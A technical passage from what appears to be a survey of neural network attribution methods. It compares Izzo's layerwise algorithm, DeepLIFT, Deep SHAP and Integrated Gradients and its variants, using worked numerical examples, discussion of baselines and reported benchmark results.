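Izzo's Algorithm 2 applies the repeated steps to one neuron at a time, which avoids averaging over the whole network. It starts with the first hidden layer and computes how much each input contributes to each neuron. It then treats those neurons as the inputs to the next layer and continues this way until it reaches the output.

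The algorithm uses small steps only where the link function requires them. Izzo calls a link function trivial if its derivative is constant once its output is known, and gives linear functions, the ReLU and generalisations of the ReLU as examples. Taken literally, this definition would include the logistic function, because its slope, s(1 − s), depends only on its output s. The examples suggest that Izzo meant piecewise linear functions.

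Each layer produces a matrix with one entry for each pair of connected neurons. In all but the first matrix, the algorithm removes the size of the lower neuron's activation, leaving only a coefficient. Multiplying the matrices gives each input's contribution to the output.

In the earlier example of two logistic units in a row, h = s(x₁ + x₂) and y = s(8(h − 0.5)), the first matrix contains the contributions to h, 0.1205 and 0.3615. The second contains the average slope of y with respect to h, which is 0.4793/0.4820 = 0.994. Their product attributes 0.120 to x₁ and 0.359 to x₂. The total, 0.479, is exactly the change in y, whereas gradient times input attributed only 0.011.

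The example starts both units from the values they take at the input (0, 0). Without a given baseline, the algorithm must search for a starting point for each neuron with a curved link function. Two neurons in the same layer have different weights, so the search can give them different starting values for the layer below, and the algorithm must then explain that layer separately for each neuron above it. With n neurons in each of L hidden layers, Izzo gives the computational complexity as order nᴸ. For 100 neurons per layer, nᴸ is 10,000 with two hidden layers and 100 million with four.

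The search can also fail when a neuron needs starting values that the layer below cannot produce. Izzo encountered this problem only with "high and unreasonable thresholds". If the researcher has a theoretically grounded baseline, or the whole network has a unique starting point, Izzo recommends Integrated Gradients instead.

Izzo illustrates the method on two small networks. One is a regression network trained on the American Housing Survey, with 162 features and 51,808 observations. It has a linear layer of 16 neurons, a tanh layer of 4 and a linear output. Stacked bars show the contributions for 20 observations, with the features grouped into six topics. The other network predicts diabetes from 8 features, using 768 records. It has a linear layer of 6 neurons, a ReLU layer of 4 and a sigmoid output, and its bars show contributions towards classifying a person as diabetic.

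The charts show that the method can produce readable decompositions, but not that it is more accurate than deep Taylor decomposition or any other method, because Izzo makes no comparisons and reports no approximation errors. The diabetes network would also be a poor test of accuracy. Its only curved link function is the sigmoid at the output, which multiplies every contribution by the same number, so a one-step expansion from the same starting point would have ranked the features identically.

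### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues published DeepLIFT in 2017, before Izzo's paper appeared. DeepLIFT uses the secant slope at every neuron and needs much less computation. Izzo reports having written the first draft before learning of it.

DeepLIFT requires the user to supply one baseline input, called the reference. It runs the network on the reference and on the input being explained, and records every neuron's activation both times. Each neuron has to pass back the difference between its two activations. A neuron's starting value is its activation on the reference, so DeepLIFT doesn't need to search for one.

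The method then computes multipliers. The multiplier from a neuron x to a neuron t is the contribution of x to the change in t, divided by the change in x. It resembles a derivative, but over a finite distance. Two rules cover an ordinary network:

- In a weighted sum, the multiplier of an input is its weight (the Linear rule). The bias drops out because it is the same in both runs.
- For a link function with one input, the multiplier is the secant slope (the Rescale rule).

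DeepLIFT's multipliers follow the chain rule for average slopes described earlier, so one backward pass gives all the attributions. When a neuron's weighted sum is so close to its reference value that computing the secant slope would require dividing by almost zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

The Rescale rule corrects the saturation errors described earlier. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ReLU's weighted sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the secant slope is ½ and each input gets 0.5. For s(6x₁) + s(x₂), the rule gives x₁ 0.498 and x₂ 0.231. These are the exact contributions, which gradient times input had ranked in the wrong order.

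In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with each link function's derivative replaced by its secant slope. Programmers can therefore implement it by overriding the derivatives in standard software. If Izzo's algorithm started every neuron from its activation on one reference input and treated no link function as trivial, its small steps would converge to the same attributions.

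They also showed that a common version of LRP uses a similar slope, G(u)/u. This is a secant slope measured from the origin, which is appropriate only if G(0) = 0. For the logistic function, G(0) is 0.5, so at a weighted sum of 0.01, G(u)/u is about 50, while the secant slope between 0 and 0.01 is 0.25. In their experiments, this version of LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for sigmoid networks.

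DeepLIFT multiplies secant slopes, each of which averages one neuron's slope separately. The product of these averages generally differs from the average of the slopes' product, so DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of inputs from networks for digits, photographs and film reviews, and compared the change in output with the sum of those inputs' attributions. DeepLIFT usually behaved very similarly to Integrated Gradients, so they consider it a good and faster approximation.

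The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. The Rescale rule covers only functions with one input, so it doesn't apply to products. One example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), a function that Ancona and colleagues use. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 2), its output rises from 0 to 4. Using secant slopes at the ReLUs and an ordinary derivative at the product attributes 4 to each input, for a total of 8, twice the actual change.

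Newer methods combine secant slopes with a separate rule for products. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) does this for VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture in four directions and multiplies activations. It applies the Rescale rule to the model's curved activation functions and gives each factor in a product an equal share of the interaction. The attributions matched the change in output to within about two parts in ten million.

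They also tested the pixel rankings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT ranked pixels better than Integrated Gradients and an LRP method. With blurred replacements, it did about as well as the LRP method. MambaLIFT also uses the gamma rule in its convolutional layers, so these results don't isolate the effect of the secant slopes.

Kakati and Puhan show that the completeness test can miss a wrong derivative. They deliberately used one for neurons whose value equals the reference, and the attributions still added up exactly because the error was multiplied by a change of zero. They detected the error only by checking whether the multipliers approached the true gradient as the input moved towards the reference.

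### Inputs that cancel

The Rescale rule treats all the inputs to a neuron alike, so it can give no credit to an input that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 3), the output is 3. The ReLU's weighted sum rises from 0 to 2 without crossing the bend, so the secant slope is 1, and the ReLU passes back 5 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. After the subtraction, x₁ gets 5 − 5 = 0 and x₂ gets 3. Yet setting either input to zero would make the output zero. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to x₂.

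Their RevealCancel rule separates the contributions that raise the weighted sum from those that lower it. It computes the effect of each group with and without the other group present, and averages the two:

- x₁ adds 5. Alone it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5. With x₂ already present, it raises it from 0 to 2. The average is 3.5.
- x₂ subtracts 3. Alone it has no effect. With x₁ already present, it lowers the output from 5 to 2. The average is −1.5.

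After the subtraction, x₁ gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and x₂ gets 1.5, which reflects their equal roles. If every contribution has the same sign, as in the logistic example, RevealCancel reduces to the Rescale rule.

Separating positive and negative contributions isn't always an improvement. A neuron that stays off may be receiving only noise. The Rescale rule passes nothing back through it, while RevealCancel may assign its inputs positive and negative scores that cancel.

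Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits. For each of 1,000 images, they erased up to 20% of the pixels, chosen by their attributions, to make the network misclassify one digit as another. RevealCancel shifted the network's output toward the new digit more than the other methods based on backpropagation, and replacing it with the Rescale rule in some layers worsened the results. Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient times input. The researchers infer that saturation is uncommon in this network, so the test provides little evidence about whether secant slopes help.

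The second DeepLIFT experiment used artificial DNA sequences, 200 letters long, with short patterns called GATA1 and TAL1 inserted. A network was trained to detect each pattern and to detect sequences containing both. Because the sequences were artificial, the letters that should matter were known. Under gradient times input, a pattern's importance jumped once the match reached a certain strength and then hardly changed, and weak matches could get very high scores. DeepLIFT's scores rose more gradually. This supports using finite differences where a ReLU has just switched on.

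For the task that required both patterns, however, the Rescale rule sometimes missed TAL1, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The secant slope had fixed one error but not this one, which came from inputs that depend on each other. Using RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer corrected this error, and using the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers kept the noise down.

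Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend explaining the score before the final sigmoid instead of the probability after it. Suppose the sigmoid receives x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0). At (50, 0), the probability has risen by almost exactly 0.5, and x₁ gets all of it. At (100, 100), each input gets only 0.25, although x₁ is twice as large as before. Both attributions are correct for the probability, but they are misleading for comparing x₁ across the two cases. Explaining the score also avoids having to approximate the sigmoid.

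### Averaging over several references

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats DeepLIFT as a fast way to estimate Shapley values. In the logistic example, x₁ raises the output by 0.231 if it moves first and by 0.029 if it moves second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.130. The Shapley value of x₂ is 0.352. DeepLIFT assigns 0.1205 and 0.3615, which are close to the Shapley values but not equal to them, even for a single unit.

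Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for the small parts of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. For a function with one input, the result is again the secant slope. The results differ for functions with several inputs, such as the maximum. With inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a reference of zero, the gradient attributes the whole 5 to the first input. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The second input receives a share because the maximum would still be 4 without the first.

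Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* where the Rescale rule becomes approximate. The rule gives the exact Shapley value for the link function's only input, the weighted sum, but then divides that value among the separate inputs as if the whole unit were linear.

The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its reference. Chen, Lundberg and a colleague showed that this is wrong for nonlinear models. Suppose a ReLU's weighted sum is 4 for the explained input, and −4 and 4 for two equally likely references. The average reference has a weighted sum of 0, so the attributions would total 4. But the ReLU outputs 0 and 4 for the two references, an average of 2, so the correct total is only 2. Computing attributions separately for each reference gives totals of 4 and 0, which average to 2.

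Chen and colleagues prove that averaging Shapley values over the references in this way gives the right result in general. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the shap library does this averaging with one backward pass per reference. Averaging does not remove the error within each pass. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls DeepLIFT's estimates biased. It reports that a less biased method, DASP, needs at least as many model evaluations as there are inputs, whereas DeepLIFT needs a fixed number.

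A single reference also gives no attribution to any input that equals its reference value, however much the network relies on that input. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), an all-black reference gave dark pixels in small photographs almost no importance, even where they formed part of the object. Averaging over 1,000 random training images as references gave those pixels more plausible scores.

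### Is there a natural reference point?

DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP let the user choose the reference point. Izzo claims an advantage over both because the model itself provides a natural one. This claim requires a monotonic link function (one that never changes direction) whose outputs have a finite lower limit, and inputs that lie in a bounded range.

Sigmoid and tanh functions are monotonic and have finite limits. They never reach those limits, but this matters less than it did with a single Taylor step, because the secant slope accounts for the whole rise from any starting output. GELU and SiLU, which are common in recent networks, are not monotonic because they dip below zero before they rise. A regression model with a linear output has no lowest value to start from. The secant slope can be computed without monotonicity or finite limits, which are used only to find the reference.

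The conditions don't determine how to divide the output, even when they hold. Izzo's search finds the nearest point with the chosen output. For a single unit, this is the w-squared rule, so the shares depend only on the weights. If the weights are equal and the input range permits the starting point, the inputs (1, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 0) all lead to an equal split, so x₂ gets half the credit at (4, 0) even though its value is zero.

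In the formal statement of the method, every input instead starts at or below the lowest value in the data. If that value is −3 for both inputs, x₁ moves by 4 and x₂ by 6. A single outlier at −10 would increase these distances to 11 and 13 and change the attributions for every other observation.

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) proposed another rule for choosing the baseline. They call an output neutral if a decision-maker's choice depends on whether the prediction lies above or below it. Infinitely many inputs usually give that output, so they choose one where every feature is at the same percentile of its own distribution, counting from the top for features with negative weights.

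For the logistic unit with equal weights and an input of (1, 3), the three rules give different shares, assuming normally distributed inputs with an average of zero for the last one:

| Rule | Starting point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point with output 0.5 | (−1, 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest value of both inputs, −3 | (−3, −3) | 40% | 60% |
| Same percentile, output 0.5 | (0, 0) | 25% | 75% |

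The first and last rules both come from Izzo's work and use the same model and threshold. A threshold determines a natural output to compare with, but not a natural input.

The 2020 rule still requires monotonic activation functions. In a network with several layers, it produces many baselines instead of one, and Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

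They tested the rule on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card defaults. In one test, they replaced the features ranked most important with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much its performance dropped. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data. On the artificial data, a sample of baselines drawn from the dataset did best, followed by the zero baseline and then the neutral one. In another test, only the neutral baseline made the network's confidence fall steadily to zero as they removed features. That result follows partly from how they chose the neutral baseline, which is a point where the network is undecided.

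The purpose of an explanation may be a better basis for choosing the reference than the shape of the link function. Chen and colleagues explained a prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. With the general population as the reference, his age and sex dominated the attributions. With other older men as the reference, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. A doctor who wants to know why the man's risk is high for his age needs the comparison with other older men, and could not work that out from the network's link functions.

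## Integrated Gradients: adding up steps through the whole network

DeepLIFT computes an average slope for each neuron and multiplies these slopes together. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient of the whole network. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained input x and averages the gradient along the way:

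IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Economists have used this formula, called Aumann–Shapley, since 1974 to divide the cost of a project among its participants. The method needs only gradients, which any deep learning library can compute, so products and softmax need no special rules.

### Completeness and the number of steps

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the path. Its slope is

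g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

The proof assumes that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give an example where it exists at no point. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where its inputs are equal, and they are equal all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns an answer, but the answer depends on how the maximum is written. If a programmer writes it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the library sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, then x₂ receives all the attribution. Swapping the two inputs in that expression gives all the attribution to x₁. A smooth approximation to the ReLU would give each input half.

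In practice, a sum over m points replaces the integral:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each term is a one-step expansion that covers 1/m of the distance, with the derivative taken at the end of the step. For a smooth function, the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, as it did for a single unit. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the formula is gradient times input.

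The network s(6x₁) + s(x₂), in which gradient times input ranked the inputs in the wrong order, shows how quickly the sum improves:

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.211 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.228 | 0.652 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.231 | 0.721 |
| Exact | 0.498 | 0.231 | 0.729 |

Ten steps are enough to correct the order. Adding the gradient at the baseline and giving both it and the last gradient half weight would bring the ten-step total to within 0.1% of the exact value.

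Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For a highly nonlinear machine translation system, they used 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two disagree. This check takes little computation and is worth doing every time, but it can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel in the total.

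### How the path divides interactions

A second-order Taylor expansion doesn't determine how two inputs should share a term that depends on both. Integrated Gradients divides the term by averaging each input's derivative along the path from the baseline to the input. For example, take f = x₁x₂ and a baseline of zero. At position α on the path, the derivative with respect to x₁ is αx₂, which averages to x₂/2 over the whole path. Multiplying by x₁ gives x₁x₂/2, so x₁ gets half of the term and, by symmetry, x₂ gets the other half.

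For x₁²x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ at position α is 2α²x₁x₂. The average of α² between 0 and 1 is one third, so multiplying the average derivative by x₁ gives x₁ two thirds of the term. x₂ gets the other third. In general, an input with exponent k in a term of total degree K gets k/K of that term. In the earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 3), this rule splits the cross term 2x₁x₂ equally, so x₁ gets 4 in total and x₂ gets 12.

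Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use such terms to compare methods. They expand the network around the baseline and sort the terms into independent effects, which involve one input, and interactions, which involve several. They then prove that each of fourteen methods is a weighted sum of these effects. The weights are easy to see in f = x₁² + x₁²x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the independent effect is 4, the interaction is 12 and the output is 16:

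| Method | Independent effect of x₁ | Interaction | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the baseline | lost | lost | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | counted twice | twice to x₁, once to x₂ | 32, 12 | 44 |
| Removing one input at a time | kept | all of it to each input | 16, 12 | 28 |
| Shapley value | kept | half to each | 10, 6 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | kept | two thirds to x₁, one third to x₂ | 12, 4 | 16 |

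Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input differently, as keeping a single first-order term, which comes from an expansion around the input. In the expansion around the baseline, gradient times input multiplies each term by the input's exponent, and Integrated Gradients also divides by that term's total degree.

One proposal is that a faithful attribution method should assign each input its own independent effect and divide the whole of each interaction among only the inputs involved. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule meet these criteria. Deep Taylor decomposition does not, because it assigns nothing to inputs with negative contributions and assigns the interactions among them to other inputs.

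An earlier version of this analysis, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, faulted DeepLIFT for giving every input a share of all the higher-order terms. For a single unit, this description and the later one give the same numbers. In the (x₁ + x₂)² example, x₁ gets 4 whether we take a quarter of the total of 16 or add its own effect of 1 to half of the interaction of 6.

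These principles aren't enough to choose between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients' split by exponents also depends on how the modeller measures the inputs. Suppose x₁ is the side of a square plot. If the modeller inputs the area z = x₁² instead, x₁²x₂ becomes zx₂ and the shares change from two thirds and one third to half each, although every prediction stays the same. The Shapley value gives each input half in both cases.

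A trained network may need very many Taylor terms to approximate its output. The earlier paper compared Integrated Gradients with its own second-order formula on handwritten digits. The two differed by 3.5% for a small fully connected sigmoid network and by 40% for a convolutional one. On the convolutional network, the second-order expansion missed the output change by 42% on average. Taylor terms are therefore better for understanding what a method does than for computing attributions.

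### Why chained slopes can give a different answer

Averaging the gradient of the whole network gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and show with two small networks that DeepLIFT lacks it:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. The networks therefore give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1.

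On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output is zero until α = ½ and then rises with a gradient of (1, −1). The average gradient over the whole path is (½, −½), so Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

DeepLIFT gives the same answer for f. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the secant slope is ½. In g, the inner ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its slope is ⅔, which turns x₁'s change of 3 into 2. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. DeepLIFT therefore attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂ for g.

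The two answers differ because the hidden activations of g don't move in a straight line. While x₁ is below 1, x₂ is already growing, so the outer ReLU's input falls from 0 to −⅓ before it rises to 1. The outer ReLU is off for the first half of the path. A secant slope misses this because it depends only on the endpoints, 0 and 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues count this against DeepLIFT. They argue that when two sets of parameters give the same function, training may reach either one by chance, and attributions should not depend on which it reaches. This is persuasive for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs. But someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer might accept, or even want, different attributions for f and g.

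Ancona and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT usually differ little in trained networks, except where activations multiply. In their example, the product of two ReLUs, the output is 4. Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to the output, while DeepLIFT's attributions add up to twice the output.

They also proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied can make the attributions of every set of inputs add up to the effect of removing that set, even if the method satisfies completeness. They tested sets of different sizes, using 100 random sets of each size on about a thousand examples per dataset. Attributions from removing one input at a time correlated best with the actual effect for small sets, but the correlation fell as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect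 of many inputs. For one handwritten zero, deleting the pixels that ranked highest under single-pixel removal lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following Integrated Gradients' ranking lowered it more.

### Why a straight path?

The completeness proof works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, but the choice of path determines how interactions are divided among the inputs. For f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, a path that moves x₁ first and then x₂ gives the whole product to x₂, because the output stays at zero until x₂ moves. Reversing the order gives it all to x₁.

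Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify the straight-line path. They argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero attribution for irrelevant inputs, and that among path methods only the straight line always treats symmetric inputs alike. Later work found counterexamples to both claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn review these counterexamples and give corrected versions of the claims.

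The first step adds a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values towards their final ones. Methods that satisfy this condition together with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for irrelevant inputs are averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. The Shapley value is one such method, and it averages over all the orders in which inputs can move one at a time.

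Symmetry alone doesn't single out the straight line, because it restricts the path only when two inputs have the same starting value and the same final value. A method could follow the straight line in those cases and another path in the rest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units are shifted or rescaled. We can then rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so symmetry forces them all to move together. In the original units, this path is the straight line.

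This argument covers only methods that use a single path, which excludes the Shapley value. Three other characterisations in the paper cover attribution methods in general, and each assumes an axiom that the Shapley value violates. One of these axioms is proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, then with a baseline of zero the attributions must be proportional to the inputs. In the logistic example, Integrated Gradients gives x₂ three times as much as x₁, but the Shapley value doesn't. Another characterisation takes as an axiom that each Taylor term is split among the inputs in proportion to their exponents, and extends this rule to smooth functions by continuity.

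The 2025 results make the uniqueness claim rigorous, but they give no reason to prefer the straight line to the Shapley value unless the reader finds proportionality compelling. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference here "somewhat subjective". Computation is a more practical reason to choose Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value averages over very many orders of the inputs, and following just one order takes one evaluation per input, or 10,000 for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

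### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated Gradients is supposed to solve saturation, because its path includes the stretch where the output rises. In the fireboat photograph, that stretch ended at about α = 0.2. But the path also includes the flat stretch, and most of the points fall there when the steps are equal.

The gradient can be nonzero even where the output is flat. Suppose two pixels each change by 1 along the path, and their derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5 over the last 70% of it. Over that stretch, the output stays constant, but the pixels' attributions change by 0.35 and −0.35. These changes cancel in the total, so the completeness check can't reveal them.

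Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters. They cut each path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change, and computed the attributions from the two parts separately. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, they compared the overall size of the two sets of attributions:

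| Classifier | Average position of the cut | Size of late part ÷ size of early part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The late part accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions are larger than the early part's in all three networks. For Inception-v3, the full attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the late part's and 0.63 with the early part's (1 would mean identical directions). The two parts' attributions had a similarity of only 0.26 with each other.

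The simplest remedy is to stop at the cut and use only the early part, whose attributions add up to 90% of the change. Miglani and colleagues tested this by removing pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two output curves. For Inception-v3, the early part gave the largest area, at 0.284, compared with 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the late part. The early part was also the least sensitive to small random changes in the image. Both results held for all three classifiers.

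They explained the raw class score, as DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. Explaining the softmax probability p instead of the score multiplies the score's gradient by p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when the network is confident. This can suppress the late noise, but only if p gets close to 1. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the attributions, which takes little extra work.

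### Weighting the steps

Integrated Decision Gradients, by Walker and colleagues, replaces the arbitrary cut at 90% with a continuous weight. It multiplies the gradient at each point by g′(α), the rate at which the output is changing there, so flat stretches contribute nothing. It also spaces its steps unevenly. A first pass measures the output at evenly spaced points, and a second pass distributes the gradient evaluations in proportion to how much the output rose in each segment. In one example, 31 of 50 points fell in the first fifth of the path.

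On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this method beat Integrated Gradients, the early-part method and two curved-path methods on all twelve combinations of test and network. With ResNet-101, deleting pixels in order of relevance gave an area under the score curve of 0.108, compared with 0.148 for the early-part method and 0.181 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). In a separate comparison, uneven steps alone improved Integrated Gradients from 0.167 to 0.146, the weight alone improved it to 0.135, and both together improved it to 0.110.

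Walker and colleagues' method does not satisfy completeness, although they say it keeps this and the other properties of Integrated Gradients when the output never falls along the path. The weighted attributions add up to the integral of g′(α)², not of g′(α). For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2, g′(α) is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so the method gives 2 although the output rises by only 1. Doubling a model's output would also quadruple the attributions. Where the output falls along the path, an input that causes the fall gets a positive attribution, because its own contribution and the weight g′(α) are both negative.

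The deletion and insertion tests can't detect these problems because they use only the order of the pixels. The method may well be the better choice for a heatmap, but its values aren't shares of the output.

### Curved paths and nearby points

Other methods change the path so that it avoids flat regions. Guided IG moves the features with the smallest derivatives first, and keeps every feature between its baseline value and its final value. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) drop that restriction and let the network choose both the path and the baseline:

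1. Pick a reference example from a different class.
2. Starting at the explained input, take small steps that make the network's last hidden layer more like its response to the reference.
3. Use the point where the steps end as the baseline, and add up the gradients of the original class score along the route.

The steps follow a gradient that separates the two classes, so the score falls quickly and little of the path lies where the score is flat. On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge compared the attributions with the known positions of the objects. IG² scored 0.805, Guided IG 0.599 and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline 0.536. Integrated Gradients with baselines drawn from other classes scored 0.666, so part of the improvement comes from a better baseline. In the deletion test, Integrated Gradients with these baselines did about as well as IG² (0.116 against 0.115). On a set of classified questions,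 all the path methods scored within 0.005 of each other in the insertion test.

IG² explains why the network predicted one class rather than another, which is often what people want to know. But it uses a different baseline for each input, so attributions are hard to compare across inputs.

SmoothTaylor, from *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), uses noisy samples around the input instead of a path. It adds random noise to the input x many times, takes a one-step expansion from each noisy point z back to x, and averages the terms (xᵢ − zᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(z). The noise has to be large enough to reach other linear regions, because every sample within one region has the same gradient and averaging cannot smooth it.

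With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and many samples, the average approaches −σ² times the average second derivative of f with respect to xᵢ. It therefore describes curvature near the input, not how much each pixel contributed to the output. For f(x) = x², this limit is −2σ² at every x, whether the output is 1 or 100.

The rankings were still useful. Goh and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the most relevant regions with noise and measuring the area under the score curve, where lower is better. On DenseNet121, Integrated Gradients scored 23.63 with a black baseline and 21.43 with an average of 20 noise baselines, while SmoothTaylor scored 21.13 at its best fixed noise level. Averaging noise baselines therefore achieved most of the gain over the black baseline without SmoothTaylor. Choosing SmoothTaylor's noise level separately for each image lowered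 the score to 19.55, but this figure is too favourable because the search minimised the same score that the test reports. SmoothTaylor's heatmaps were clearly smoother, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

### Choosing a baseline

Like DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to an input that equals its baseline value. Zhuo and Ge show an example with a photograph of a Doberman, where the method, using a black baseline, gives no attribution to the dog's black coat and highlights the white background.

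Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score close to zero and carries no signal. They warn that the score alone isn't enough, because one could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the microscope. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no real word. They justify this by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

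Averaging over several baselines makes the attributions depend less on any one of them, as it does for DeepLIFT. Random noise is a common choice, but Goh and colleagues point out that the network wasn't trained on noise images or black ones, so its response to noise may be no more meaningful than its response to a black image.

### Normalisation near zero

A zero baseline causes a further problem in networks that normalise their activations. Root-mean-square normalisation gives almost the same output for a vector and for a thousandth of that vector, so nearly all the change along a path from zero happens at the very start.

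For the vector (3, 4) again, with a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the square root, the first output rises from 0 to 0.849 along the path and has already reached 0.816 at α = 0.001. A sum over 100 equal steps misses almost all of this rise and gives a total of 0.0008. With 1,000 steps the total is 0.074, and with 10,000 it is 0.70. Including the gradient at the baseline makes the 100-step error larger, because the slope there is 3,000 and that step alone adds 30 to the total. Steps evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale would be much more accurate, since they would place as many points between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.1 and 1.

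Even with more accurate steps, the attributions depend on the constant that programmers add only to avoid dividing by zero. The exact attributions are 5.12 for x₁ and −4.27 for x₂, both several times the output in magnitude. If the constant is 10⁻¹² instead, they almost double to 8.87 and −8.02, although their total is still 0.849 and the network's output at (3, 4) is practically unchanged. This happens because the derivatives grow in proportion to 1/α close to the baseline, and the constant determines where that growth stops.

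A baseline away from zero avoids this. With a baseline of (1, 1), where the first output is 1, the attributions are 0.583 and −0.735. They add up to the actual change of −0.152, and the constant barely affects them. Transformers normalise in every block, so a path that scales all of a model's token vectors from zero is likely to have the same problem. This may be one reason Integrated Gradients with 20 steps did so poorly in the comparison with AttnLRP.

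### What a complete attribution can't tell you

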